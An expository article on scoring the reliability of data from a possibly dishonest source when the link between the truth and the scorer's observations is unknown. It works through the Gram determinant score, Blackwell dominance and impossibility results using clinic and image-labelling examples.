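# Scoring data from a strategic source when the experiment behind the evidence is unknown

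## The scoring problem: a hidden truth, a report and a related observation

Data reliability scoring is the problem of judging how closely a dataset matches the facts it describes when nobody can check those facts directly. A source knows the true values and gives the scorer a report, which may contain honest mistakes or deliberate distortions. The scorer, who might be an insurer, a regulator or a company buying data, never sees the true values but does see something that depends on them, such as a blood test for each patient. The scorer doesn't know the strength of this dependence or even its direction. Using only the report and the blood tests, the scorer wants to compute a number that is higher for more faithful reports. *Data Reliability Scoring* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sets out the problem in this form and proposes a solution, the Gram determinant score.

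Health insurance shows how much money can depend on this problem. In Medicare Advantage, the part of the American Medicare programme that private insurers run, Medicare pays plans more for members with more recorded diagnoses, and the plans record more diagnoses than doctors in the traditional programme do. According to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a status report from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, the causes include fuller documentation and fraudulent diagnostic data, and separating all the factors is "in many cases not possible, given available data". The commission projects that Medicare will spend 14%, or $76 billion, more on these members in 2026 than it would in the traditional programme. Not all of the extra spending comes from diagnosis coding, since some members cost less than the payment formula predicts.

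Other cases also pair a report with a related observation. Car insurers set policies based on what drivers tell them, and can compare those reports with readings from telematic devices, which record how a car is driven. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments allocated medical resources by case numbers, and could also count deaths, which are linked to cases by the fatality rate. A company that buys labelled images can run them through a neural network that was not trained on the labels, and use the resulting lists of numbers as evidence of what the images show.

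| Case | True data | Report | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital billing | Patients' disease states | Diagnoses sent to the insurer | Blood tests or imaging |
| Epidemic | Actual case numbers | Published case numbers | Deaths |
| Image labelling | What each picture shows | Labels from the annotators | Numerical features from a neural network |

### The model

Suppose there are N records and d possible labels. The true data, x, are the labels the source holds, one per record. The reports, x̂, are the labels it submits. The observations, y, are what the scorer sees, also one per record. They can be of a different kind from the labels. For example, a diagnosis is "sick" or "healthy", while a blood test is "positive" or "negative".

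Two tables relate the true labels, reports and observations. The first, P, is what statisticians call an experiment. It gives the probability of each observation given each true label, with one column per true label, so each column sums to one. Each record's observation is drawn at random from the column for its true label, independently of all other records. The second table is the misreport matrix, Q, whose entry Q(i, j) is the share of records with true label i and reported label j. Each off-diagonal entry is the share of records with one kind of error, so these entries are all zero in an honest dataset.

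Chen and colleagues treat only the observations as random. The true data and the reports are fixed, so Q is calculated by counting. The scorer knows neither table.

### A clinic with 1,000 patients

Take a clinic that reports each of 1,000 patients as sick or healthy. Half of them are truly sick. A blood test is positive for 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, which gives this experiment P:

| | Truly sick | Truly healthy |
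|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Test negative | 0.20 | 0.90 |

If the clinic is honest, Q has 0.50 in each diagonal cell and zero elsewhere. Now suppose that the clinic earns more for sick patients and pads its report: it picks 100 healthy patients at random and reports them as sick. The misreport matrix becomes:

| | Reported sick | Reported healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Truly sick | 0.50 | 0 |
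| Truly healthy | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The scorer sees neither of these tables. It has 1,000 pairs, each a report and a test result. Since the order of the patients does not matter, it can only count how many pairs there are of each kind. The padded report lists 600 patients as sick. On average, the 500 who are truly sick produce 400 positive tests and the 100 who are healthy produce 10, so 410 patients, or 0.41 of the total, should be both reported sick and positive.

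That calculation is one entry of a matrix product. In general, the expected share of records with observation k and report j is the sum, over all true labels i, of P(k, i) × Q(i, j), which is exactly the entry of PQ in row k and column j. For the clinic the two possible products are:

| | Honest report: sick | Honest report: healthy | Padded report: sick | Padded report: healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
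| Test positive | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Test negative | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

Real counts scatter around these figures. With 1,000 patients, the 410 would usually fall between 390 and 430, and the scatter shrinks as a share of the total as the number of records grows. With enough records, the scorer can learn PQ to any desired accuracy.

### Why more data does not separate P from Q

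What it cannot learn is which P and which Q produced the product. In the padded report 68% of the patients in the "sick" group test positive. A scorer who knew the rates of 80% and 10% could work backwards from this and conclude that one in six of the group is healthy. A scorer who does not know them faces several stories that fit equally well:

| | Truly sick | Positive among the sick | Positive among the healthy | False reports |
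|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 500 | 80% | 10% | 100 |
| Honest clinic, weaker test | 600 | 68% | 10% | 0 |
| Perfect test, careless clinic | 450 | 100% | 0% | 230 |

All three give the same expected counts of 410, 40, 190 and 360, so no number of additional patients from the same clinic would distinguish them. Chen and colleagues use the method in the last row in one of their impossibility proofs, where they treat the experiment as perfect and count its noise as part of the misreporting.

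Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. The four shares in PQ sum to one, so only three are independent, but there are five unknowns: two rates for the blood test and three independent entries of Q. Epidemiologists often face this problem because they have two imperfect tests for a disease and no reference test to check either. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) describes two standard solutions. Adding a third test on the same subjects gives seven independent counts and seven unknowns. Using two tests in two populations gives six of each, but this works only if the disease is more common in one population than in the other.

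To use the second method, the scorer would treat the clinic's report as one of the two tests and compare two towns. The method requires each test to have the same properties in every population, a condition that *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* states explicitly. This is plausible for a laboratory kit but much less plausible for a clinic with a motive, which may pad its reports heavily in one town and not at all in another. A statistician with justified prior beliefs about the error rates could combine them with the counts instead, but the clinic's scorer has no such beliefs.

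A scorer in this position needs a detail-free method, one that can compute the score from the reports and observations alone, without P, Q or any prior belief about them. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) uses the term in the same way for payment schemes that run without prior knowledge. A detail-free method still needs assumptions. The insurer need not know that the positive rates are 80% and 10%, but the rates must differ. If both rates were 30%, the reports and the results would be unrelated however honest the clinic was, and no calculation could extract information from them.

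### Conditional independence

Multiplying the two tables also assumes conditional independence, which means that once the true label is known, the report gives no further information about the observation. The calculation above used this assumption when it gave the 100 wrongly reported patients 10 positive tests, the same 10% rate as other healthy people. Report and test may still be strongly related overall, and in a useful dataset they are, but only because both depend on the patient's actual health.

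A clinic that sees the blood tests before it reports can violate the assumption. Of the 500 healthy patients, about 50 test positive. Suppose the clinic reports those 50 as sick and everyone else truthfully. Then 450 patients are positive and reported sick, and 450 are negative and reported healthy, so report and test match for 900 patients. Under honest reporting they match for only 850, so the dataset with 50 false diagnoses looks better than the true one.

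For this reason, Chen and colleagues consider the assumption more credible when the scorer reveals the observation only after the reports are in, or never shows it to the source. The assumption can still fail in either case. Lewis and Torgerson point out that two diagnostic tests with a similar biological basis tend to err together, and a clinic's reports could err together with blood tests the clinic never saw. If its doctors diagnose from a symptom that some healthy people have, and those same people tend to test positive, the reports and the tests will share errors even if no one cheated.

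### Garbling and relabelling

Garbling replaces each label with a random one that depends only on the original label. The padded report is close to a textbook case, since it is what one would expect if the clinic rolled a five-sided die for each healthy patient and wrote "sick" whenever a one came up. Garbling can only destroy information, because anyone with the honest report could produce the garbled one by rolling a die, but nobody can recover the honest report from the garbled one.

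Garbling brings the two groups' positive test rates closer together. Under honest reporting, 80% of the "sick" group and 10% of the "healthy" group test positive. Padding lowers the first figure to 68% because it adds healthy patients to the "sick" group. If the clinic assigned every patient to a group by coin toss, about 45% of each group would test positive. The scorer can see the gap between the groups without knowing what the rates should be, and a detail-free score can use only this gap.

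In relabelling, by contrast, the clinic swaps the two labels, writing "healthy" for every sick patient and "sick" for every healthy one. All 1,000 records are wrong, but no information is lost, because anyone who learns of the swap can undo it. Kong calls this a permutation strategy and gives the example of a person who answers "like" whenever they dislike something and "dislike" whenever they like it.

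A detail-free scorer cannot detect a relabelling. After the swap, 80% of the "healthy" group and 10% of the "sick" group test positive, which is also what an honest clinic would produce if its test were usually positive for healthy people. A human reader could rule that out, but only by using outside knowledge about P. With two labels, knowing that sick people test positive more often than healthy people is enough to expose the swap. Exposing a relabelling takes more knowledge when there are ten kinds of image and a neural network's unlabelled features.

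### A determinant as an area

Chen and colleagues use a determinant to express how far apart the groups are as one number. For a table with two rows and two columns, the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two. If each column is drawn as an arrow from the origin, the absolute value of the determinant is the area of the parallelogram that has the two arrows as sides. LibreTexts' *Determinants and Volumes* has the proof, along with the version for more dimensions. With three columns, the arrows span a skewed box, and the absolute value of the determinant is its volume.

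The honest clinic's product has the rows (0.40, 0.05) and (0.10, 0.45). Read downwards, its columns give the two arrows: (0.40, 0.10) for the reported sick and (0.05, 0.45) for the reported healthy. The area is

0.40 × 0.45 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.180 − 0.005 = 0.175.

When the two arrows point in the same direction, the parallelogram is flat and its area is zero. This happens with the clinic that tosses coins, where both columns are about (0.225, 0.275) because the two groups have the same mixture of patients. Relabelling swaps the arrows, which changes the sign of the determinant but not the area.

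The determinant of a product of two square tables is the product of their determinants, because applying a table multiplies the area of every shape by the same factor, and applying two tables in a row multiplies it by both factors. This property matters because the scorer sees only the product PQ. The Gram determinant score is the square of the area or volume that the columns of PQ span, so it also works when there are more possible observations than labels and the table is not square.

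### What proper scoring rules and peer prediction require

Economists and statisticians already had two families of methods for rewarding honest information, and neither fits the clinic.

A proper scoring rule pays a forecaster according to a stated probability and the eventual outcome, so that reporting an honest belief gives the highest expected payment. Brier introduced the first such rule in 1950, for forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not "play" (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). The rule needs a probability for what the scorer will later observe, such as a weather forecaster's 70% chance of rain. The clinic, however, reports only "sick", and the scorer observes a blood test. To score "sick" against a positive result, the insurer would first have to translate it into a probability of testing positive, which is the 80%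 in the first column of P. The insurer can't use a proper scoring rule because it doesn't know this link between report and outcome.

Peer prediction doesn't need an outcome, because it pays people for their reports by comparing them with other people's reports. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2021) describes it as eliciting information without verification. In Kong's account, each person is paid for a kind of similarity between their report and a peer's, chosen so that honesty is rewarded. This requires another reporter. In the clinic example, a second clinic would have to diagnose the same 1,000 patients, but an insurer normally receives one bill per diagnosis. Peers also have their own interests, and Burrell and Schoenebeck cite experimental evidence that people are willing and able to exploit such schemes by agreeing on uninformative answers. A blood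 test isn't influenced by the payment, but it also gives no diagnosis, and the scorer has to work out from the data how it relates to the diagnoses.

Data reliability scoring falls between the two. It involves one source, no known right answers, and an observation that is related to the truth in an unknown way.

### Ranking datasets and making truth the best report

Most of the older work requires only that honest reporting score highest. Chen and colleagues also require the score to rank datasets, with a higher expected score for the more reliable of any two that the chosen standard can compare. Suppose a rule gives an honest clinic 100 points, a clinic with 10 false reports 20 points, and a clinic with 300 false reports 60 points. A clinic that knows the truth and wants points will report truthfully under this rule. But the rule is useless as a measure of quality, because an insurer using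 it to choose between the two imperfect datasets would pick the worse one.

Conversely, a score can rank every dataset within some class of errors correctly and still reward a lie from outside that class. Suppose the score is the number of patients whose report matches their blood test. (This is not detail-free, since the scorer has to know that "positive" goes with "sick".) The honest report gets 850 matches and the randomly padded one gets 770, so the score ranks them correctly. But a clinic that has seen the tests gets 900 by lying. A claim that a score "works" therefore has to include the class of misreports it covers.

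Kong similarly distinguishes information elicitation, which aims to encourage honest reports, from information evaluation, which aims to identify good ones. Some evidence suggests that the two aims conflict in practice. Burrell and Schoenebeck tested peer-prediction schemes on simulated students who graded each other's work, and then on real peer-grading data. They measured how well the payments tracked the quality of the grading and how much a strategic grader could gain. Most schemes from the literature tracked quality poorly compared with simple baselines, and the ones that tracked it best were highly vulnerable to manipulation. Adding a statistical model of how students grade improved some schemes on both measures. Peer grading is a hard setting because a student typically grades only three to six submissions per assignment. Noise would be less of a problem for an insurer with thousands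 of records.

Chen and colleagues also intend the comparison to be between two reports on the same patients, with the same blood test. A single score is weak evidence about a clinic, because a low score can come from bad reports or from a blood test that barely distinguishes the sick from the healthy. The ranking holds on average over the randomness in the tests, so on a particular day a slightly padded report may beat an honest one by luck. This matters little to a buyer who compares many large datasets, but more to a clinic whose payment depends on a single draw.

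## Choosing what counts as more reliable, and what no score can rank

To score more faithful reports higher, a scorer first has to define when one report is more faithful than another. Chen and colleagues define several such orderings, each of which compares two reports on the same true data using only their misreport matrices. A score preserves an ordering if, for every experiment P in a stated class, whenever the ordering ranks one report above another, the higher-ranked report also has the higher expected score.

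### Four reports on the same patients

Take the clinic with 1,000 patients, half of them sick, and four reports it might submit:

| Report | Truly sick: reported sick, healthy | Truly healthy: reported sick, healthy | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.50, 0 | 0, 0.50 | 0 |
| Missed cases | 0.45, 0.05 | 0, 0.50 | 50 |
| Padded | 0.50, 0 | 0.10, 0.40 | 100 |
| Heavily padded | 0.50, 0 | 0.20, 0.30 | 200 |

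The exact match ordering puts the honest report above the other three and does not compare those three with each other.

Blackwell dominance ranks one report above another if the worse report is a garbling of the better one. If the better report has matrix Q, the worse one has matrix Q′ = QTᵀ, where T(k, j) is the probability that the garbling changes a reported label j to k. For example, changing each "healthy" in the padded report to "sick" with probability one quarter moves 100 of the 400 patients on average. This gives the matrix of the heavily padded report, so the padded report dominates. The ranking holds whether or not the clinic actually changed labels at random, since Q contains only the shares.

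Blackwell's theorem explains why this ordering matters to users of data. As stated in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017), one source of information is a garbling of another exactly when the other is at least as useful in every decision problem. It is easy to see why a garbling can't be more useful than the original. An insurer with the padded report can add the extra randomness itself and then follow whatever rule it would have used with the heavily padded one.

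Blackwell's order leaves many pairs unranked. In the padded report, none of the 400 "healthy" patients is sick. Randomly relabelling the missed-cases report cannot produce such a group, because its only group with healthy people also contains 50 sick ones. The missed-cases report has a "sick" group that is entirely sick, which relabelling the padded report cannot produce. So neither report is a garbling of the other. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls Blackwell's order "quite demanding" for this reason and proposes a looser one that compares more pairs.

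Hamming error counts the false labels, so it ranks all four reports in the order of the table. It treats all mistakes alike, whereas a general distance ordering gives each kind of mistake a size and adds up the sizes. Suppose the labels are stages of a disease and the size of a mistake is the number of stages it is off by. A report with 100 patients off by one stage has a total distance of 100. A report with 60 patients off by two stages has a total of 120, so it ranks as worse even though it has fewer false labels. Chen and colleagues require the distance to be symmetric, so reporting stage 1 as stage 3 must count as the same size of mistake as reporting stage 3 as stage 1. An insurer who minds overbilling more than underbilling cannot express that preference in this framework.

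Every distance ordering also has a weaker version that ranks two reports only when their errors differ clearly. It ranks one report above another only if the first report's total error is less than α times the second's, where α is a chosen factor of at most one. With α = 1/3, a report with 50 false labels ranks above one with 200 but not above one with 100.

| Pair | Exact match | Blackwell | Hamming | Hamming, α = 1/3 |
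|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest over any other | ranked | ranked | ranked | ranked |
| Padded over heavily padded | – | ranked | ranked | – |
| Missed cases over padded | – | – | ranked | – |
| Missed cases over heavily padded | – | – | ranked | ranked |

One ordering refines another if it keeps all of the other's rankings and may add others. Blackwell dominance refines exact match, because every imperfect report has the same misreport matrix as some garbling of the truth. A distance ordering with a larger α refines one with a smaller α. Neither Blackwell dominance nor the clear-gap version of Hamming error refines the other, because each ranks a pair that the other does not rank.

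### Two conditions on Blackwell dominance

Garbling alone does not give a usable ordering, because two different reports can each be a garbling of the other. Suppose one clinic labels each patient by tossing a fair coin and another labels a random 60% "sick". Either clinic could turn its report into the other's by randomly relabelling patients, so a strict ordering would have to rank each above the other. Chen and colleagues exclude such cases, including both of these clinics, by requiring misreport matrices to be invertible, which for a square matrix means that the determinant is not zero.

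Relabelling causes the same trouble. Swapping "sick" and "healthy" throughout is a garbling, and so is swapping them back. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* therefore classes Blackwell's order as a preorder, in which distinct items can tie. To break the tie, Chen and colleagues require the largest entry in each row of Q to lie on the diagonal, so the source must report each true label correctly more often than it misreports it as any other single label. This excludes a clinic that swaps every label.

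Their definition allows ties for the largest entry, so with three labels some relabellings still satisfy it. Suppose the labels are equally common, and the source reports 40% of each under its own name, 40% under the next label's name and 20% under the remaining one. If it then moves every name back by one step, 40% of each label is still reported correctly and no other share is larger. Both reports satisfy the definition, and each is a garbling of the other. To rule out such relabellings, the definition has to require the diagonal entry to be strictly the largest.

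### When the garbled report has more correct labels

Chen and colleagues also state that Hamming error refines Blackwell dominance under these two conditions. That is true of the four reports above but not in general. Consider a clinic with only 150 sick patients among 1,000, which diagnoses far too freely. It then picks a random 20% of its "sick" reports and changes them to "healthy":

| | Reported sick: before → after | Reported healthy: before → after |
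|---|---|---|
| Truly sick | 100 → 80 | 50 → 70 |
| Truly healthy | 400 → 320 | 450 → 530 |

Both matrices are invertible, and in each, the largest entry of every row is on the diagonal. The change is pure garbling, yet it raises the number of correct labels from 550 to 610. Four out of five "sick" reports had been false, so retracting some at random corrects 80 labels and makes only 20 correct ones wrong.

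The published proof goes wrong at one step, where it bounds each entry of Q by the diagonal entry in the same row. The sum that follows requires a bound by the diagonal entry in the same column. The claim becomes true if each diagonal entry is also strictly the largest in its column, meaning that more of the patients reported as sick are sick than healthy. With two equally common labels, this follows from the row condition. Otherwise it is an extra assumption, and a clinic that overdiagnoses a rare disease will violate it.

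A score that preserves Blackwell dominance must rank the report with 550 correct labels above the one with 610, because anyone who holds the first report can produce the second from it. Labeling everybody healthy would give even more correct labels, 850, but no information.

### How the impossibility proofs work

Chen and colleagues prove their impossibility results for a score that receives the exact table PQ, as it would with unlimited data. They do this by finding situations that produce the same tables but require opposite rankings. A score computed from the table gives the same result in each situation, so it must be wrong in at least one.

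Real scores use counts, but the results still apply to the usual kinds of score. If a score averages a loss over the records, its expectation depends only on PQ. For any other smooth function of the counts, this becomes true as the dataset grows.

### Labels that the observations cannot separate

The simplest failure occurs when two labels lead to the same observations. Suppose a clinic has 300 diabetes patients with complications and 300 without, and the insurer sees a blood sugar test that comes out positive equally often in both groups. If the clinic swaps the labels of 50 patients in each direction, 100 labels are false, but the table of labels and test results does not change. The clinic can also profit undetected by moving 100 uncomplicated cases into the better-paid group, because an honest clinic with 200 uncomplicated and 400 complicated cases would produce the same table. No score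 can preserve even the exact match ordering here.

Trouble can arise even if every label has its own pattern of observations. Take 600 patients who are healthy, at an early stage or at a late stage of a disease, with a test that is positive for 10%, 50% and 90% of them respectively. The clinic's report mistakes 100 late cases for healthy people. Someone then changes a random 10% of the "healthy" labels to "early" and a random 10% of the "early" labels to "healthy":

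| True state | Reported healthy | Reported early | Reported late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 100 → 90 | 0 → 10 | 0 |
| Early | 0 → 20 | 200 → 180 | 0 |
| Late | 100 → 90 | 0 → 10 | 200 |
| Expected positive tests | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 180 |

The garbling raises the number of false labels from 100 to 130 but doesn't change the expected table. The original "healthy" group was half healthy and half late-stage, so 50% of it tested positive, the same rate as in the early-stage group. Mixing the two groups therefore changes nothing the scorer can observe.

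The columns of P are linearly dependent in this example, since the early-stage column is the average of the other two. Linear independence means that any two groups with different mixtures of true labels have different expected observations. With two labels, this only requires the two positive rates to differ. Chen and colleagues prove that a score cannot preserve Blackwell dominance if it must handle even one linearly dependent experiment. The weights in the dependence have to be rational numbers, because the proof builds a dataset out of whole records. As in the table, they take two different mixtures with the same expected observations, make each one a reported group, and garble between the groups.

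Exact match needs a weaker condition, because under a fixed experiment a false report can reproduce the honest report's table only if two columns of P are identical. In the three-stage example, honest reporting gives groups with positive rates of 10%, 50% and 90%, and any mixing brings at least two of these rates closer together. Mutual information is a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) sets out when garbling strictly lowers measures of this family. For the clinic, its condition is that the garbling mixes labels with different observation patterns. So if all columns of P differ, mutual information computed from the exact table ranks the truth above every lie except a relabelling.

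Chen and colleagues consider linear independence a mild requirement. If the entries of P were drawn at random from a continuous range, with at least as many possible observations as labels, its columns would be linearly independent with probability one. A scorer can also combine several measurements into one richer observation. The argument is convincing for image features but weaker for a cheap medical test. A test with only two results cannot have linearly independent columns for three labels. Disease stages also often move a measurement along one scale, with the middle stage's column close to a blend of its neighbours' columns.

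### Why a consistent relabelling always escapes

If the original clinic swaps all its labels, it produces the same table as an honest clinic whose test has the two positive rates reversed. If that second clinic swaps its labels, it produces the original clinic's honest table. A score that always favours honesty would have to score the original clinic's honest table higher than the other table in the original clinic, and lower in the second.

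Chen and colleagues use this argument to show that no score can preserve exact match over all linearly independent experiments unless relabellings are ruled out. Kong and Schoenebeck prove a similar result for payments to any number of people, and it holds even if the scheme has to guard against only one particular relabelling. Suppose the labels are cat, dog and fox, and the lie replaces cat with dog, dog with fox, and fox with cat. If honesty always paid more than this lie, honesty in the original setting would pay more than honesty in a setting where the names have shifted by one, because lying in the original setting produces the same reports as honesty in the shifted one. Likewise, honesty would pay more after one shift than after two, and more after two than after three. But three shifts restore the original names, so honesty in the original setting would have to pay more than it does,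 which is impossible.

Later work on peer prediction treats this as a fixed limit. *Carrot and Stick* (2024), which designs payments for people who compare items, requires only that truth-telling pay at least as much as any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, with ties allowed for relabellings. Kong and Schoenebeck regard such guarantees as strong, because relabelling seems "unnatural, risky" and takes as much effort as telling the truth. The point about risk is less reassuring for a single source, because relabelling in peer prediction is risky only when it depends on peers doing the same. A clinic that swaps "sick" and "healthy" in its reports gets the honest score with certainty, without coordinating with anyone. If 5% of its patients are sick and the insurer pays for each sick patient, the swap lets it bill for the other 95%.

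More observations would not reveal which hidden class is which. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, show that three or more conditionally independent measurements generally determine all the hidden probabilities of such a model, but only up to the names of the hidden classes. They consider this sufficient for most statistical practice, where no one benefits from mislabeling the classes.

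The scorer needs outside knowledge to rule out relabelling. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) studies payments to participants who train a shared model without pooling their data. In its two-label case, an established peer-prediction scheme pays 0.5 for both truthful and flipped labels. The paper's own scheme pays strictly more for truthful labels, assuming that accurate participants agree on each label more often than chance and that fewer than half of the participants deviate. An insurer facing one clinic has no honest majority to rely on, but it can assume that the clinic reports each true label correctly more often than it reports it as any other label. Researchers who train models on noisy labels make a similar assumption, and *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*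 (2021) points out that it selects one of K! possible orders for K labels. Ten kinds of image have 3,628,800 possible orders.

### Why no score can count errors

Hamming error fails even when the experiment is linearly independent, nobody relabels and most records of every label are correct. Chen and colleagues prove this with three labels. For example, suppose there are 3,000 pictures, 1,000 each of cats, dogs and foxes, and the observation is an image classifier's guess. The labels form a circle from cat to dog to fox and back to cat. The classifier is right 74% of the time and otherwise names the next animal in the circle. Annotator A is right 80% of the time and otherwise names the previous animal, while Annotator B is right 70% of the time and otherwise names the next one.

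The two reports give these expected counts:

| Classifier's guess | A: cat | A: dog | A: fox | B: cat | B: dog | B: fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 592 | 52 | 356 | 596 | 222 | 182 |
| Dog | 356 | 592 | 52 | 182 | 596 | 222 |
| Fox | 52 | 356 | 592 | 222 | 182 | 596 |

A and the classifier agree only when both are right, which happens for 0.80 × 0.74 = 59.2% of the pictures. B and the classifier also agree when both make the same mistake, so they agree on 0.70 × 0.74 + 0.30 × 0.26 = 59.6%. If the classifier were instead perfect, the same agreement rates would mean that A is right for 59.2% of the pictures and B for 59.6%.

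| Share correct | Classifier right 74% of the time | Classifier always right |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 0.800 | 0.592 |
| Annotator B | 0.700 | 0.596 |

No score can preserve Hamming error here, because it would have to favour A in one case and B in the other, and the two cases have identical tables. The example also rules out preserving any other symmetric distance. A's mistakes all go one way round the circle and B's all go the other way, so the average size of a mistake is the same for both, whatever sizes the distance assigns. The average is also the same when the classifier is perfect, although the mistakes then go both ways.

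The proof moves noise from the experiment into the misreport matrix. *Stochastic Matrix Factorization* (2016) describes the general problem, which is that inserting a matrix A and its inverse between two factors leaves their product unchanged, PQ = (PA)(A⁻¹Q). If PA and A⁻¹Q are both valid tables, they give another explanation of the same data. The factors are unique, apart from the order of the labels, if the data contain enough pure cases. For the clinic, these would be a test result that only sick people have, another that only healthy people have, a reported group with no sick people and a reported group with no healthy people. With two labels, requiring such groups already amounts to assuming that the report has no errors, so the requirement can't be used to check the report.

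The clinic with 150 sick patients gives a starker conflict with only two labels. If its test is perfect, the two reports have 550 and 610 correct labels. The same tables arise if 500 of the 1,000 patients are sick and the test is positive for 20% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, but then the first report is entirely correct and the second contains 100 errors. A score based only on these tables therefore cannot distinguish a fully correct report from one with 450 false labels.

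Neither example applies if the ordering ranks only clear gaps. With a perfect classifier, A has 1,224 errors and B has 1,212, a difference of 1%, so any α below 0.99 leaves that pair unranked. In the two-label example, the pair with 390 and 450 errors is unranked for any α below about 0.86. This is why the Gram determinant score, which preserves the exact match and Blackwell dominance orderings for linearly independent experiments, can preserve the Hamming error ordering only when gaps are clear and errors are few.

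### Which ordering suits which use

Exact match is usually enough for payment, since the insurer only needs honest reports to earn the most and doesn't have to rank dishonest ones. Besides conditional independence, the insurer must assume that no two labels produce the same observations (or full linear independence, if it uses the Gram determinant) and that the clinic will not relabel everything.

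The insurer also has to decide what counts as the true data. If it chooses the patients' actual diseases, an honest but fallible clinic never submits a perfect report, and the exact match ordering doesn't rank it above a dishonest one. The insurer can instead treat the clinic's own diagnoses as the true data and count the doctors' mistakes as part of the experiment. Honest reporting then ranks first, provided any lie depends only on the diagnosis and not on other signs related to the blood test.

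Exact match is not enough for a buyer choosing between imperfect datasets, and the right ordering depends on how the buyer will use the labels. Blackwell dominance suits a buyer who will analyse them statistically and can allow for errors. *Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2024) applies it to training data, based on how much a dataset reveals about the parameters of the best model. Filtering a dataset using only what is already in it, or adding synthetic data from a model trained on it, produces a garbling of the original. The best model obtainable from the original then has an expected loss at least as low as the best obtainable from the garbled version. For record-by-record reports, the buyer must assume linear independence and that each true label appears most often under its own name. Blackwell dominance does not rank two datasets with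 different kinds of error, such as missed cases and padding, so it does not support the numbers a score would give them.

Hamming error or another distance suits someone who acts on each label as written, such as an insurer paying per diagnosis. This user needs the strongest assumptions: linear independence, few errors, and a gap between the datasets that must be wider when label frequencies are more unequal. The clinic with 150 sick patients and hundreds of false diagnoses is far outside these limits, and the report with more errors can score higher there.

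## Computing the Gram determinant score

Chen and colleagues define the Gram determinant score, the squared volume that the columns of PQ span, as

Γ = det((PQ)ᵀ(PQ)),

where ᵀ turns the rows of a table into columns. For a table with two rows and two columns, Γ is just the determinant squared. The honest report has an area of 0.175, so its score is 0.0306. The padded report has an area of 0.41 × 0.36 − 0.04 × 0.19 = 0.14, so its score is 0.0196. The idea comes from determinant mutual information, which Kong introduced for comparing two people's reports, with the observation taking the place of one person.

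The product (PQ)ᵀ(PQ), called a Gram matrix, always has one row and one column per label, so it has a determinant even when PQ is not square. Its entry for two labels is the chance that two independently drawn records carry those labels, in that order, and have the same test result. For the padded report it is:

| | Second record: sick | Second record: healthy |
|---|---|---|
| First record: sick | 0.2042 | 0.0848 |
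| First record: healthy | 0.0848 | 0.1312 |

Its determinant is 0.2042 × 0.1312 − 0.0848² = 0.0196, as before. The score is high when records with the same label tend to have matching results and records with different labels do not.

### Separating the test from the report

The transpose of a product is the product of the transposes in reverse order, so (PQ)ᵀ(PQ) = Qᵀ(PᵀP)Q. All three factors on the right are square, even if P is not, so their determinants multiply. Since Q and Qᵀ have the same determinant,

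Γ = det(PᵀP) × det(Q)².

The first factor depends only on the test, and the second depends only on the true data and the report. The scorer observes only their product. If two reports describe the same patients with the same test, the first factor is the same for both, so the report with the larger det(Q)² has the higher score.

For the clinic, PᵀP contains the chances that two patients have the same result: 0.68 for two sick patients, 0.82 for two healthy ones and 0.26 for one of each. Its determinant is 0.49. With a two-result test this factor is always the squared difference between the positive rates, here (0.80 − 0.10)². The four reports from the previous section score as follows:

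| Report | False labels | det(Q) | Γ | Share of the honest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0.250 | 0.0306 | 100% |
| Missed cases | 50 | 0.225 | 0.0248 | 81% |
| Padded | 100 | 0.200 | 0.0196 | 64% |
| Heavily padded | 200 | 0.150 | 0.0110 | 36% |

If the test were weaker, positive for 50% of the sick and 40% of the healthy, the first factor would be 0.01 and all four scores would be 49 times smaller, but the last column would not change.

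det(PᵀP) can be read as the quality of a test with two possible results, but not of tests in general. Suppose the laboratory starts to split positive results into strong and weak ones. Of the sick, 60% are strongly positive and 20% weakly positive; of the healthy, 2% and 8%. The insurer learns everything from the new test that it did from the old one, and more, yet det(PᵀP) falls from 0.49 to 0.32 because two patients in the same state are now less likely to get the same result. Kong (2026) shows in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* that this problem is hard to avoid. A measure of dependence must be zero everywhere if it is zero for independent variables, varies smoothly with the probabilities (even where some of them are zero), and never rises when someone garbles the variable with more possible values. The problem doesn't affect the ranking of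 two reports if the scorer divides the results into the same categories for both.

### Why garbling shrinks the volume

Starting from the honest report, the clinic pads the sick group by moving a random fifth of the healthy group into it. This cuts a fifth off the arrow for the reported healthy and adds that piece to the arrow for the reported sick. Shortening the healthy arrow by a fifth reduces the parallelogram's area by a fifth. Adding the piece to the sick arrow slants the parallelogram but doesn't change its area, because the piece is parallel to the healthy arrow. The area therefore falls from 0.175 to 0.140, and the score, which is the area squared, falls to 64% of its original value.

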